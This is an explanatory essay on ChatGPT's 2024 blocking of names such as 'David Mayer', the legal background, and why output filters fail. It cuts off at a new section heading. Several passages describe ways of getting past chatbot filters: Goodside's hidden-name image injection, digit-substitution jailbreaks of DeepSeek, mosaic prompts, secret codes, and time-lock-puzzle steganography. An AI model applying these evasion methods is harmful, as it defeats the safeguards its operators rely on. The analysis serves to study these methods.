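On 26 November 2024, Reddit users began asking why ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". By that weekend, people were trying many ways to get it to write the name. ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" or reported an error, and then closed the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes a user who typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. That failed too, which suggests that a filter was checking ChatGPT's replies as well as users' messages.

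404 Media found that the names of two law professors had the same effect, and users soon assembled a list of six:

| Name | Probable person | Possible reason for the block | In early December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over the bribery claim | Still ended chats |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor and Fox News contributor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him | Still ended chats |
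| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None known | Still ended chats |
| Guido Scorza | Board member of Italy's data-protection authority | Wrote about using European privacy law to delete ChatGPT's data on him | Still ended chats |
| David Faber | Presenter on the business channel CNBC | None known | Still ended chats |
| David Mayer | Unclear | A tool's mistake, according to OpenAI | Worked again |

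The names worked normally in OpenAI's API and in the Playground, its testing site for developers. Willison also wrote that only the consumer apps had the problem. So the model could write "Jonathan Zittrain", but something in the ChatGPT app stopped the name from reaching the screen.

OpenAI lifted the Mayer block by 3 December. A spokesperson told *The Guardian* that one of the company's tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". According to a *New York Times* report, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, the tool had flagged it to protect privacy. OpenAI wouldn't discuss individual cases, but its spokesperson Metin Parlak said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

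### What OpenAI confirmed and what others inferred

Ars Technica claimed in a headline to know why the names stopped ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called that claim false and said the article offered the same speculation as everyone else. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars article, replied in the comments that OpenAI had added the names to a hard-coded filter that dated from the Hood settlement and was meant to stop ChatGPT from making up false information about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this.

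The two sides were partly answering different questions. Edwards had good evidence of how the chats ended, since a fixed error that appears in the app but not in the API strongly suggests a separate filter. His evidence of why OpenAI chose each name was thinner. In the article, he says only that the other names were "likely" there because of complaints, and OpenAI's silence doesn't confirm his explanation.

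The complaint theory fits Hood well and Turley fairly well, although Turley told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. It fits Zittrain less well, since he said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him and didn't know why it had. It also doesn't explain why Mark Walters, an American radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, wasn't on the list. When Ars Technica typed his name, ChatGPT responded normally.

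Another theory was that OpenAI had blocked people connected with *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against it, which cites work by both professors. Ars Technica and 404 Media each tried the names of other writers cited in the suit, and none of them caused an error.

Some users thought "David Mayer" referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, but nobody produced evidence. Techdirt considered a British-based theatre historian of that name more likely. The historian spent his last years dealing with cancelled travel and frozen payments because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the block was related to the historian.

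Some people asked ChatGPT why it stopped. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* quotes a reply that gave "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as the reasons. ChatGPT's reply to *The New York Times* was that it wasn't sure what had happened. Neither reply is evidence of the cause, because a model can't inspect a filter that runs outside it.

Better evidence came in May 2026, when four Canadian privacy regulators, one federal and three provincial, published the results of a joint investigation into OpenAI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) says OpenAI told the regulators that it uses a blocklist when someone asks it to correct false information and it can't. The regulators' full report adds that the list can include a person's name, and that filters check both users' prompts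 and ChatGPT's replies for it.

This supports Edwards on the mechanism and general purpose, but it doesn't explain the individual names. OpenAI described to the regulators a process in which a person first makes a request and proves who they are, which doesn't match what Zittrain said about his own case. Either OpenAI also added names on its own initiative, or the tool that wrongly flagged Mayer had flagged others.

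OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced when it lifted the remaining five blocks, or whether it lifted all of them. *The New York Times* tested four of the names in the first week of December 2024 and found them still blocked. The Canadian report shows that OpenAI had kept the ability to block a name, but not whether or when it lifted these blocks. By 2026 the company also had a narrower tool that can hide a single detail about a public figure. Using that tool instead would make sense for people like Turley, but OpenAI hasn't published a list of whom it blocks or how.

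### Other people affected by the filter

Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of people may be called David Mayer. A teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and a David Mayer who wanted help with a CV would have had to leave out his own name. A filter that looks only for a string of letters is bound to confuse people who share a name. Banks and airlines had already made this mistake with the historian when they matched his name to a watch list.

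The filter could also interfere when ChatGPT read a page containing a blocked name. Ars Technica expected ChatGPT to be unable to answer questions about the magazine's own article, because the article printed the names. A website owner could have added one of the names to a page to keep ChatGPT away, much as bloggers later did with Claude's test string.

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, showed that the name could stop ChatGPT even when a person could barely see it. He put "David Mayer" in a pale font in a picture of a maths equation, and the session stopped when ChatGPT read the picture. A user who saw only the equation would not have known why. This was a prompt injection that denied service by triggering a refusal, and it needed only a name, with no instruction.

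The block also removed all true information about the people on the list. A user who asked about Brian Hood could no longer learn from ChatGPT that he was a whistleblower. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain co-founded and directs, posted a screenshot of ChatGPT failing to say who Zittrain was, along with his comparison to Windows's "blue screen of death". Turley complained that OpenAI had dealt with the problem "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals in question".

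That quotation comes from *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* by the columnist Ted Rall, who says ChatGPT blocked him too after he wrote that it had defamed him. His name isn't on the lists that Ars Technica and Techdirt published, so this claim rests on his own account. Rall wants Americans to have a right not to be removed from the record by a company.

### What defamation law asks of a chatbot company

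No court or regulator appears to have ordered OpenAI or any of its competitors to block a person's name entirely in a chatbot. Defamation law would be an odd basis for such an order, because it deals with false statements that damage someone's reputation, while blocking a name also blocks true and harmless statements, such as that Brian Hood is a mayor.

The best-known American ruling came in the case of Mark Walters, whose name ChatGPT never blocked. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun regulation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl soon realised the accusation was false and didn't publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

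In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI disclosed in its terms that the system makes mistakes, and Riehl had other material about the case that contradicted the accusation.

Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. A private person in Georgia must at least prove negligence, and Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. The judge declined to rule that releasing a system that sometimes makes things up is negligent in itself. She also held that Walters was a public figure because he was a broadcaster with a large audience. American law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly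 ignored the possibility, and Walters could not prove it. He also hadn't lost anything, since the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it.

The ruling helps AI companies less than the result suggests. It comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it, and it depends heavily on the reader having been sceptical and well informed. A job applicant would have a much stronger case if an employer believed a similar accusation and turned them down. A company would also find it harder to win on malice if its chatbot kept producing a particular falsehood after someone had told the company about it.

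That last point may explain the name filter better than any legal duty does. Once a company receives a complaint, it knows about the error. It can't guarantee that its model won't repeat the error, but it can stop the model from printing the complainant's name. Techdirt called this perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, and argued that liability should instead fall on users who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. That argument works for a journalist like Riehl, but it is less convincing for someone whose reputation suffers among people who ask a chatbot privately and never publish anything.

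Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025, saying its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. According to Starbuck, Meta responded to his earlier complaints by making the chatbot refuse to discuss him in text, but its voice feature kept repeating false claims. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised and acknowledged that the company's fix hadn't dealt with the underlying problem. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise it on political bias in its AI.

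He then sued Google in October 2025 over invented allegations that included sexual assault, and asked for at least $15 million. Google sought to have the case dismissed. By the end of 2025, the court had not ruled on whether Google was liable. The Meta case set no precedent either, because Meta settled.

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had mixed up his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so there was no public ruling on the merits. Blocking Battle's name would have been a poor remedy, because he needed Bing to distinguish him from the terrorist.

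When courts do intervene, they can prohibit a specific statement. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI, prohibiting its chatbot Grok from repeating the false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Grok could still discuss Campact. American courts are warier of banning speech in advance, and those that allow injunctions in defamation cases generally limit them to statements already found to be false.

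### What European data-protection law asks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can complain that a company is handling inaccurate information about them, even if they can't show that it hurt their reputation. Article 5 requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Article 16 gives people a right to correction, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in certain circumstances, such as when a company has no lawful reason to keep the data.

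None of these articles mentions blocking a name. Article 18 comes closest, by letting someone who disputes the accuracy of data about them require a company to restrict its use while the company checks. But the restriction is temporary and covers only the disputed data, which is rarely everything a company holds about a person.

Regulators soon tested these rights on ChatGPT. In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, whose board included Scorza, temporarily banned the service. One condition for its return was that people must be able to have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI, which was also dealing with Hood's lawyers that April, accepted the authority's conditions, and ChatGPT came back at the end of the month. A name filter looks like a crude attempt at erasure, though the conditions did not include one.

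In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It said it could block data in answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything about them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had introduced a form for requesting removal of personal data, but didn't expect it to solve the problem.

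OpenAI says its models don't contain copies of facts, so there is no entry to correct. But noyb still holds the company responsible, arguing that a business that can't obey the law on accuracy shouldn't produce information about people.

The dispute depends partly on whether a model holds personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model itself does not, although its output can contain such data. On that view, filtering the output might be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious that December, saying that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. If the false date counts as data inside the model, a filter hides the date but leaves it there.

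In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made it easier to believe.

ChatGPT had gained web search by the time noyb complained, and it no longer told this story about Holmen. noyb still asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, arguing that a company can't hide false information from users while still processing it internally. A name block would not meet that standard, and neither of noyb's complaints appears to have led to a published decision requiring one.

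### Blocking a name and correcting a fact

Suppose a chatbot gives a politician's birthday as 3 May when it is really 5 March. A correction makes it answer "5 March". A targeted block makes it leave out the birthday but still describe the politician's career. A name block ends the conversation, so the user learns nothing about the career either.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when it receives such a request, it first checks that the information concerns the person asking and that ChatGPT produces it. It then considers the circumstances, including whether the person is a public figure. If the information is wrong, the company may train the model further to fix it. If that doesn't work, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to the blocklist.

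The regulators accepted that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that an error will never return. They wrote that in such cases blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction". OpenAI also told them that it could not yet retrain a model to forget one person. Researchers are still working on that problem.

They did object that some people are left out. If several people share a name and OpenAI can't tell which of them the information is about, it neither corrects nor blocks the information. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures for how often this happens. So a person with a common name may get no help with a false story, even though the Mayer case showed that the filter could block a common name.

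The regulators investigated the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and concluded that OpenAI had failed to give people a proper way to correct their information. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but said it can now prompt ChatGPT to search the web before answering questions about someone who has asked for a correction. It said it can now also block particular details about a public figure without blocking the rest.

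Web search probably reduces false claims about people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-5's reasoning version, in which the rate of invented facts in short biographies was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. In an older OpenAI test that asked questions about people and didn't allow web searches, the company's models were right only 41% of the time on average. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and biographies of well-known people are easier to get right. Search is less useful for someone with almost no presence online, and it may increase errors if the web pages are wrong.

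Because of these measures, the federal commissioner declared the complaint about correction "conditionally resolved". That ruling is probably the most detailed official judgement so far on blocking a name. The commissioner allowed the practice as a fallback and welcomed a narrower replacement, but didn't require either. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta had a more basic objection that no output filter can resolve. They said OpenAI had trained its models on people's data without valid consent and could not now obtain it.

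### Public figures and free expression

Public figures are the most likely to find false claims about themselves in a chatbot, since users ask about them most. They also have the weakest case for being removed from it. Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data from the right to erasure when it is necessary for freedom of expression and information, and voters have an interest in being able to ask about a mayor.

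Search engines provide the closest precedent. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled, in a Spanish man's case against Google, that people can sometimes have links removed from the results of a search for their name. The court said that a person's role in public life could justify keeping the links. Even when a request succeeds, Google still shows other results for the name, and the original page stays online. ChatGPT's filter was far more drastic, as if Google had returned an error page to anyone who searched for "Brian Hood".

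OpenAI's current policy broadly follows the European approach. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists the factors the company considers, including a person's public role, the accuracy and age of the information, and the harm it might do. OpenAI is more likely to remove details about someone's health or religion than information about their professional conduct. No single factor is decisive, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. If OpenAI refuses a request, the person can complain to a data-protection authority. The company also says it can't investigate disputed facts, so people have to provide proof that a claim about them is false.

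OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it decides who counts as a public figure by looking for a significant presence on the internet, usually a Wikipedia page. It tends to refuse to delete information that is part of the person's public persona. The regulators said they didn't have enough evidence to judge whether this process works. By OpenAI's standard, Turley, Zittrain and Faber would all have been poor candidates for a complete block in 2024.

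Besides using the blocklist, OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for certain private information, even when it is publicly available. A trained model can consider the question as well as the name, so it could discuss a senator's votes but decline to give the senator's home address. Jailbreaks can get around this training, making it less reliable than a blocklist, which may be why OpenAI wanted to filter the names of people who had threatened to sue.

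The Canadian investigation did lead to one measure directly about names. OpenAI agreed to test, within six months, a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the name or date of birth of a public figure's child, unless the child is also a public figure. The models would refuse even when a current web page gives the answer. The case for withholding a name is much stronger for these children than for public figures, because the children didn't choose public life and the public loses little by not knowing. The regulators' overview describes the safeguard as refusing requests for the name, so it need not stop a conversation in which the name happens to appear.

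## Can an output filter keep a name out of text?

A filter can keep one exact spelling of a name out of a chatbot's replies, but it is much harder to stop the replies from identifying the person by a different spelling or without a name at all. A filter that catches more of these replies usually costs more to run and blocks new kinds of harmless text.

### What the filter is for

Suppose Petra Vale is the mayor of Osterby, an invented town. She was once a witness in a fraud trial, and a court order forbids anyone from revealing this. A chatbot sometimes confuses her with the defendant and says she went to prison. Another Petra Vale sells flowers in a different town.

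The company that runs the chatbot might want to hide the string "Petra Vale", hide the identity of the witness, or stop the false claim about prison. Each aim calls for a different decision on the same replies:

| Reply | Hide the string | Hide the witness's identity | Stop the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Petra Vale opened the new library." | Block | Allow | Allow |
| "The witness was the mayor of Osterby." | Allow | Block | Allow |
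| "Osterby's mayor went to prison for fraud." | Allow | Allow | Block |
| "Petra Vale sells the best tulips in town." | Block | Allow | Allow |

Brian Hood had complained about a false claim, but ChatGPT's old name filter hid strings of text. A string filter gets three of these four replies wrong, whether the aim is to protect the witness or to stop the false claim about prison. Protecting the witness requires working out what a reader could infer from a reply. OpenAI's newer tool for blocking single details about a public figure comes closer to what is needed to stop the false claim, which is to check whether a reply presents it as true.

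### Building the filter in stages

Suppose the company wants to keep every mention of the mayor out of the chatbot's replies. The simplest filter is an exact match, which compares the reply with the stored name character by character. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact-match filter for both prompts and replies, meant for terms such as offensive words and competitors' names. A customer can list up to 10,000 words, according to AWS's *GuardrailWordPolicyConfig*.

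The strictest exact match misses "PETRA VALE", "Vale, Petra", "Mayor Vale" and even the correct name with two spaces between the words. It also blocks the florist mentioned at the start.

Microsoft lets customers turn a blocklist on separately for input and output. With only the output filter on, a user can type the mayor's name and get a full page about her that uses "she" and "her" instead of the name. A user can get the name itself by asking who runs Osterby if only the input filter is on.

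Next, the filter normalises the spelling before checking for a match. It converts everything to lower case, removes accents and extra spaces, and changes look-alike characters back to letters, such as 3 to E. The word filter from Stream, a company that sells chat and moderation software, ignores capitalisation and adjacent punctuation, and can also detect plurals and letters swapped for digits.

Normalising catches "P3TRA  VALE" but can also make the filter block harmless text. A filter that ignores capitals would block a Spanish travel review that says "Petra vale la pena", meaning that the ancient city of Petra is worth the trip. If it also removes all spaces and punctuation, to catch a name typed with gaps or dots between the letters, it blocks "At the Hotel Petra, valet parking is free", because "petravalet" contains "petravale". Stream avoids this by matching only whole words, but a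 whole-word filter can miss the spaced-out letters. Neither version catches the misspelling "Petra Vail" or the name in Cyrillic letters, Петра Вейл.

A single pattern rule can cover several forms of a name. Programmers write these rules as *regular expressions*, a compact notation for sets of strings. For example, `P(etra|\.) Vale|Vale, P(etra|\.)` matches "Petra Vale", "P. Vale", "Vale, Petra" and "Vale, P." Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* gives a limit of 1,000 characters per pattern. The pattern for Petra Vale also blocks Paul Vale when a bibliography lists him as "P. Vale". A rule for "Mayor Vale" would block any other mayor called Vale, including one who died in 1850. The rules also miss any variation that nobody anticipated, so each nickname or foreign spelling needs another rule.

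A name-recognition model marks the parts of a text that name people, places and organisations. It can usually distinguish the woman from the city, so the Spanish review gets through again. The filter can then compare each person's name with a list of known versions of the blocked name, including those in other alphabets, and allow for small differences. One measure of difference is *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters you would have to add, delete or replace to turn one string into another. "Petra Vail" is two edits from "Petra Vale", but so is "Peter Vale", and "Petra Dale" is only one edit away. A filter loose enough to catch the misspelling therefore blocks two people with different names. It still misses "the mayor of Osterby", which contains no personal name.

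The last stage is a classifier that judges which person the text refers to. The company gives it a short description of the mayor, and it reads the whole exchange. It can allow text about the florist's tulips and block a reference to "the mayor of Osterby". But many texts don't contain enough evidence to identify the person. A birthday poem for Petra Vale, for example, could be for either woman. The classifier may also block text that the earlier stages would have allowed, such as a notice that the mayor will open the fair at noon, or an answer about the mayor's salary that applies to whoever holds the job.

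A user can still ask for the name in code, as in other jailbreaks, or in parts, such as the first five letters of the mayor's name in one message and the rest in another. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may detect this, but not if the user asks the second question from a different account. Even a successful block can reveal whose name the company is hiding, for example when a user asks for all the mayors in the county and the reply breaks off at Osterby.

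### How many blocks concern the right person?

An exact-match filter is inaccurate for common names even when nobody is trying to get around it. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies that contain "Petra Vale", and 200 of them are about the mayor. The filter blocks all 10,000, including 9,800 about other people with that name, so 98% of the blocks are errors.

The same calculation works for other filters. Let *q* be the share of replies with the name that concern the intended person, *h* the share of those that the filter blocks, and *f* the share of the remaining replies that it blocks by mistake. Then

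share of blocks that are errors = (1 − *q*)*f* / [(1 − *q*)*f* + *qh*]

For an exact match, *h* and *f* are both 1, so the share of blocks that are errors is 1 − *q*, or 98%. A classifier that blocks 95% of the replies about the mayor and 5% of those about his namesakes would stop 190 of the first group and 490 of the second, so 72% of its blocks would still be errors. To get that share below half, the company would have to block under 2% of the replies about namesakes.

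An exact-match filter blocks a smaller share of replies about the wrong person when the name is unusual and belongs to someone famous. If 95% of the replies containing the name concern a well-known senator, only 5% of the blocks hit somebody else. But 5% is the error rate only if the company wants to block every reply about the senator. If it only wants to block a false story, and ten of the 10,000 replies repeat it, then 99.9% of the blocks are errors, no matter how rare the name is.

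### DeepSeek's disappearing answers

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has removed answers after users had begun reading them. In January 2025, the news agency AFP asked it about alleged human rights abuses in the Xinjiang region, and DeepSeek accurately listed many of the allegations. A couple of seconds later the answer disappeared, and a message said the question was "beyond my current scope". An answer about Taiwan vanished in the same way (Taipei Times, 2025). The German broadcaster DW also saw an answer about Taiwan's status disappear within seconds that month.

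DeepSeek gave no answer to AFP's question about China's president, Xi Jinping, although it had answered the same question about Donald Trump in detail. In the second half of 2025, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek to compare the leadership styles of Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin. A reply appeared and then vanished, according to the group's *Controlling information in the age of AI*. The group also asked for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole list vanished when the reply reached "Liu…", the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Peace Prize and died in detention.

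Reporters Without Borders concludes that the mention of Xi caused the first deletion, which is likely, but the group couldn't inspect the filter. The Nobel list doesn't show that DeepSeek blocks everyone called Liu, a very common surname. The filter may have checked a few more characters than the screen had displayed. Either way, the deletion came too late to hide the scientists' names, and anyone recording the screen during the Xi test would have kept the comparison.

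In January 2025, a Reddit user got past DeepSeek's restrictions by asking it to replace some letters with digits, the Daily Dot reported. The chatbot then discussed the man who blocked a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. The user asked about an event, and published tests of this trick on leaders' names are hard to find. Reporters Without Borders later found that asking DeepSeek questions in English, French or Japanese made almost no difference, but it doesn't report trying altered spelling.

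The website's filter is only one of DeepSeek's restrictions. People can also download the company's R1 model and run it on their own computers, where the filter can't delete its answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the downloaded model still avoids sensitive subjects, so DeepSeek had apparently trained it to. They collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of them. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. Naseh and colleagues also devised a jailbreak that got past the restrictions on about 98% of the questions.

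*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examines cases where R1 does write out its reasoning, comparing how many words related to the question appear in the reasoning and in the final answer. The reasoning contains more of these words for nearly all of the 99 sensitive topics tested. The paper interprets this as suppression, which may be right, but reasoning often restates the question at length, so some difference would be normal on any subject.

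Research published in 2026 still finds that Chinese models avoid these subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports complete refusals and evasive answers in its tests on Taiwan. A study in *PNAS Nexus*, covered in the Croatian tportal article *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*, tested Chinese and foreign models on more than a hundred political questions. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM. These reports cover refusals and inaccurate answers, so the Reporters Without Borders test appears to be the latest published evidence of answers disappearing.

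Unlike OpenAI when it blocked the name "David Mayer", DeepSeek also has a legal reason to filter its output. Reporters Without Borders says Chinese rules from 2023 ban AI content that could incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image.

### Models can write around a filter by accident

A model's output can also get past a filter when nobody is trying to evade it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) studied filters that stop a model from copying its training data word for word. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had one that blocked suggestions sharing roughly 150 characters with public code.

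The researchers asked Copilot for a well-known function from the video game Quake, and the filter blocked the output. When they gave some variables French names, Copilot continued in French and produced the same function, which the filter allowed. In other tests, they gave Copilot widely copied text without asking for a change of style. Its continuations sometimes got through because they contained misspellings, different capitalization or altered spacing. The altered spacing was a surprise because Copilot's documentation said the filter ignored spacing. The researchers suspect that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

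They then built a stricter filter, called MemFree, that works while the model is writing. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another. The list is a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that never misses a sequence stored in it but occasionally gives a false match for one that isn't. It took up 1.6 gigabytes for 800 gigabytes of training text because the researchers stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times.

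MemFree blocks every exact copy of the sequences on its list, but the model could still write near copies by changing one token in every ten or so. MemFree made the output less similar to the original text for all four model sizes tested, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, but in 0.16% of samples it made the output noticeably more similar.

Ippolito and colleagues tested code and long passages, not names, but a name filter built this way would probably have the same weakness. If the model has written "Mayor Petra" and the filter forbids "Vale", the next most likely token might be "V." or the start of "Valle", and the sentence would still be about the same woman. Ending the whole reply, as ChatGPT did, prevents this but also discards everything else in it.

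### Why a filter can't check every possible meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish rules about strings from rules about meaning. A program can enforce a ban on particular words by searching for them. To enforce a ban on instructions for tax fraud, it has to determine what the text means, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that no program can do this in every case.

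Their first argument is about computer code, which chatbots can read and write. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computing, implies that no general method can tell from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a user might give the chatbot a program that calculates for a long time and then prints either "Petra Vale" or a cake recipe. A filter can't always predict which one without running the program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. But checking programs is still hard in practice, and malware writers have exploited this for years.

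Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user can decode *g*(*x*), where *g* is any reversible code, to recover the original text *x*. The user learns the same thing from both texts, so a filter that bans *x* for its meaning should also ban *g*(*x*). But the filter has no list of the codes the user knows. The user and the chatbot may have agreed that "Today's soup is tomato" stands for "The witness was Petra Vale". A filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish this from a real menu. Any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one in some code, so a filter that has to block every disguised version of a forbidden text must block either all texts or none.

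The proof is valid, but it sets a very strict standard, requiring the filter to block a reply if *any* user could decode it into something forbidden. It also assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes, although a model that can run programs would make fewer. A filter that reads the whole exchange may also have the user's description of the code. That helps with a simple code like the soup, but if the user describes the code as a program, the filter again has to predict what a program will do.

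Glukhov and colleagues also describe *mosaic prompts*, in which a user asks for a forbidden text in innocent parts. Someone who wants ransomware can request its component functions in separate chats, since each function also has legitimate uses. The user needs to know how the parts fit together, which takes some skill for ransomware but almost none for the two halves of a name. To prevent this, a filter would have to block "Petra" on its own, which would also block mentions of the city and of everyone else called Petra.

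A company can guarantee that a chatbot never outputs a name by letting it send only replies that somebody has checked and approved in advance. Osterby's town hall could run a chatbot this way for questions about parking permits and bin collections, but the chatbot could not write its own replies.

### Filters that are faster than the model

Companies want filters that cost much less to run than the chatbot itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether such a filter can catch every harmful prompt. They prove that for some models it can't, provided that *time-lock puzzles* exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long time to solve, even with many computers working on it at once. Their version uses the formula

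*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the two primes has to start with *r* and square it *t* times in a row, keeping the remainder at each step. The person who chose the primes has a shortcut.

For example, take *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11. The slow method takes ten squarings and ends at 16. Someone who knows the primes can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2^4, which is also 16. The primes of 77 are easy to find, but nobody has a practical method for factoring a well-chosen number with hundreds of digits. The number of squarings, *t*, can be in the billions.

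In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request inside an innocent-looking prompt. The attacker writes this prompt with a text-generating program, which normally uses random numbers to choose each word, and replaces those numbers with the hidden material. The chatbot's model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

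Rewriting each prompt before it reaches the model may not help. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark (a hidden signal in text) can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can hide instructions that survive the same editing.

They prove a similar result for replies, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, whether a reply is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that no practical filter could solve. Their more concrete example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

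No ordinary chatbot is known to look for puzzles in the random choices behind a user's wording. Ball and colleagues admit that they had to build a contrived model, but warn that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that seemed artificial until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but they prove only that no fast filter can protect every possible model.

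They also say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A program can find the ten-character string "Petra Vale" in any text almost instantly. Their proofs are therefore no argument against a filter that only has to hide this string, though they do matter to a company that wants to hide everything someone could learn from it.

### Making accidental output rare

The proofs show that a filter can't stop every possible attack on every possible model, but they don't measure how often a name will appear when an ordinary person asks an ordinary question. If 995 of every 1,000 replies that name the mayor use the normal spelling, even an exact-match filter will stop 99.5% of them. MemFree is an encouraging precedent because it reduced copying considerably, though near copies still got through.

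Making the false story about prison rare may be nearly enough, because it harms the mayor when people read and believe it. A user who had to agree on a secret code with the chatbot to get the story has good reason to doubt it. A classifier that checks for this particular claim could stop most ordinary repetitions without hiding her work as mayor.

The witness needs stronger protection, because one user who learns her identity can post it for everyone else. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating problems like this as computer security problems, by controlling who can use a system and monitoring what they do with it. The company could also keep the court's files out of the documents the chatbot searches. But if the model learned the witness's identity during training, a filter would hide it without removing it from the weights.

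## Can a model be made to forget a public figure?

Developers can train a model to stop answering most direct questions about a famous person, but no published method appears to remove everything the model has learned about them without damaging its other knowledge. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, particular knowledge. So far, most unlearning methods have been better at hiding knowledge than at removing it.

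A perfectly unlearned model would behave like one that had never read about the person. The surest way to achieve this is to delete every document about them and retrain the model from scratch, which costs far too much to do for each request. Finding every document about a celebrity is also nearly impossible. A model's knowledge of the novelist Stephen King presumably comes from reviews, interviews, film listings, quizzes and other writers' biographies, many of which also taught it about other people. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) question what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star. They expect people to use the legal right to erasure only for documents that are rare in the training data.

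### How a model recognises a name

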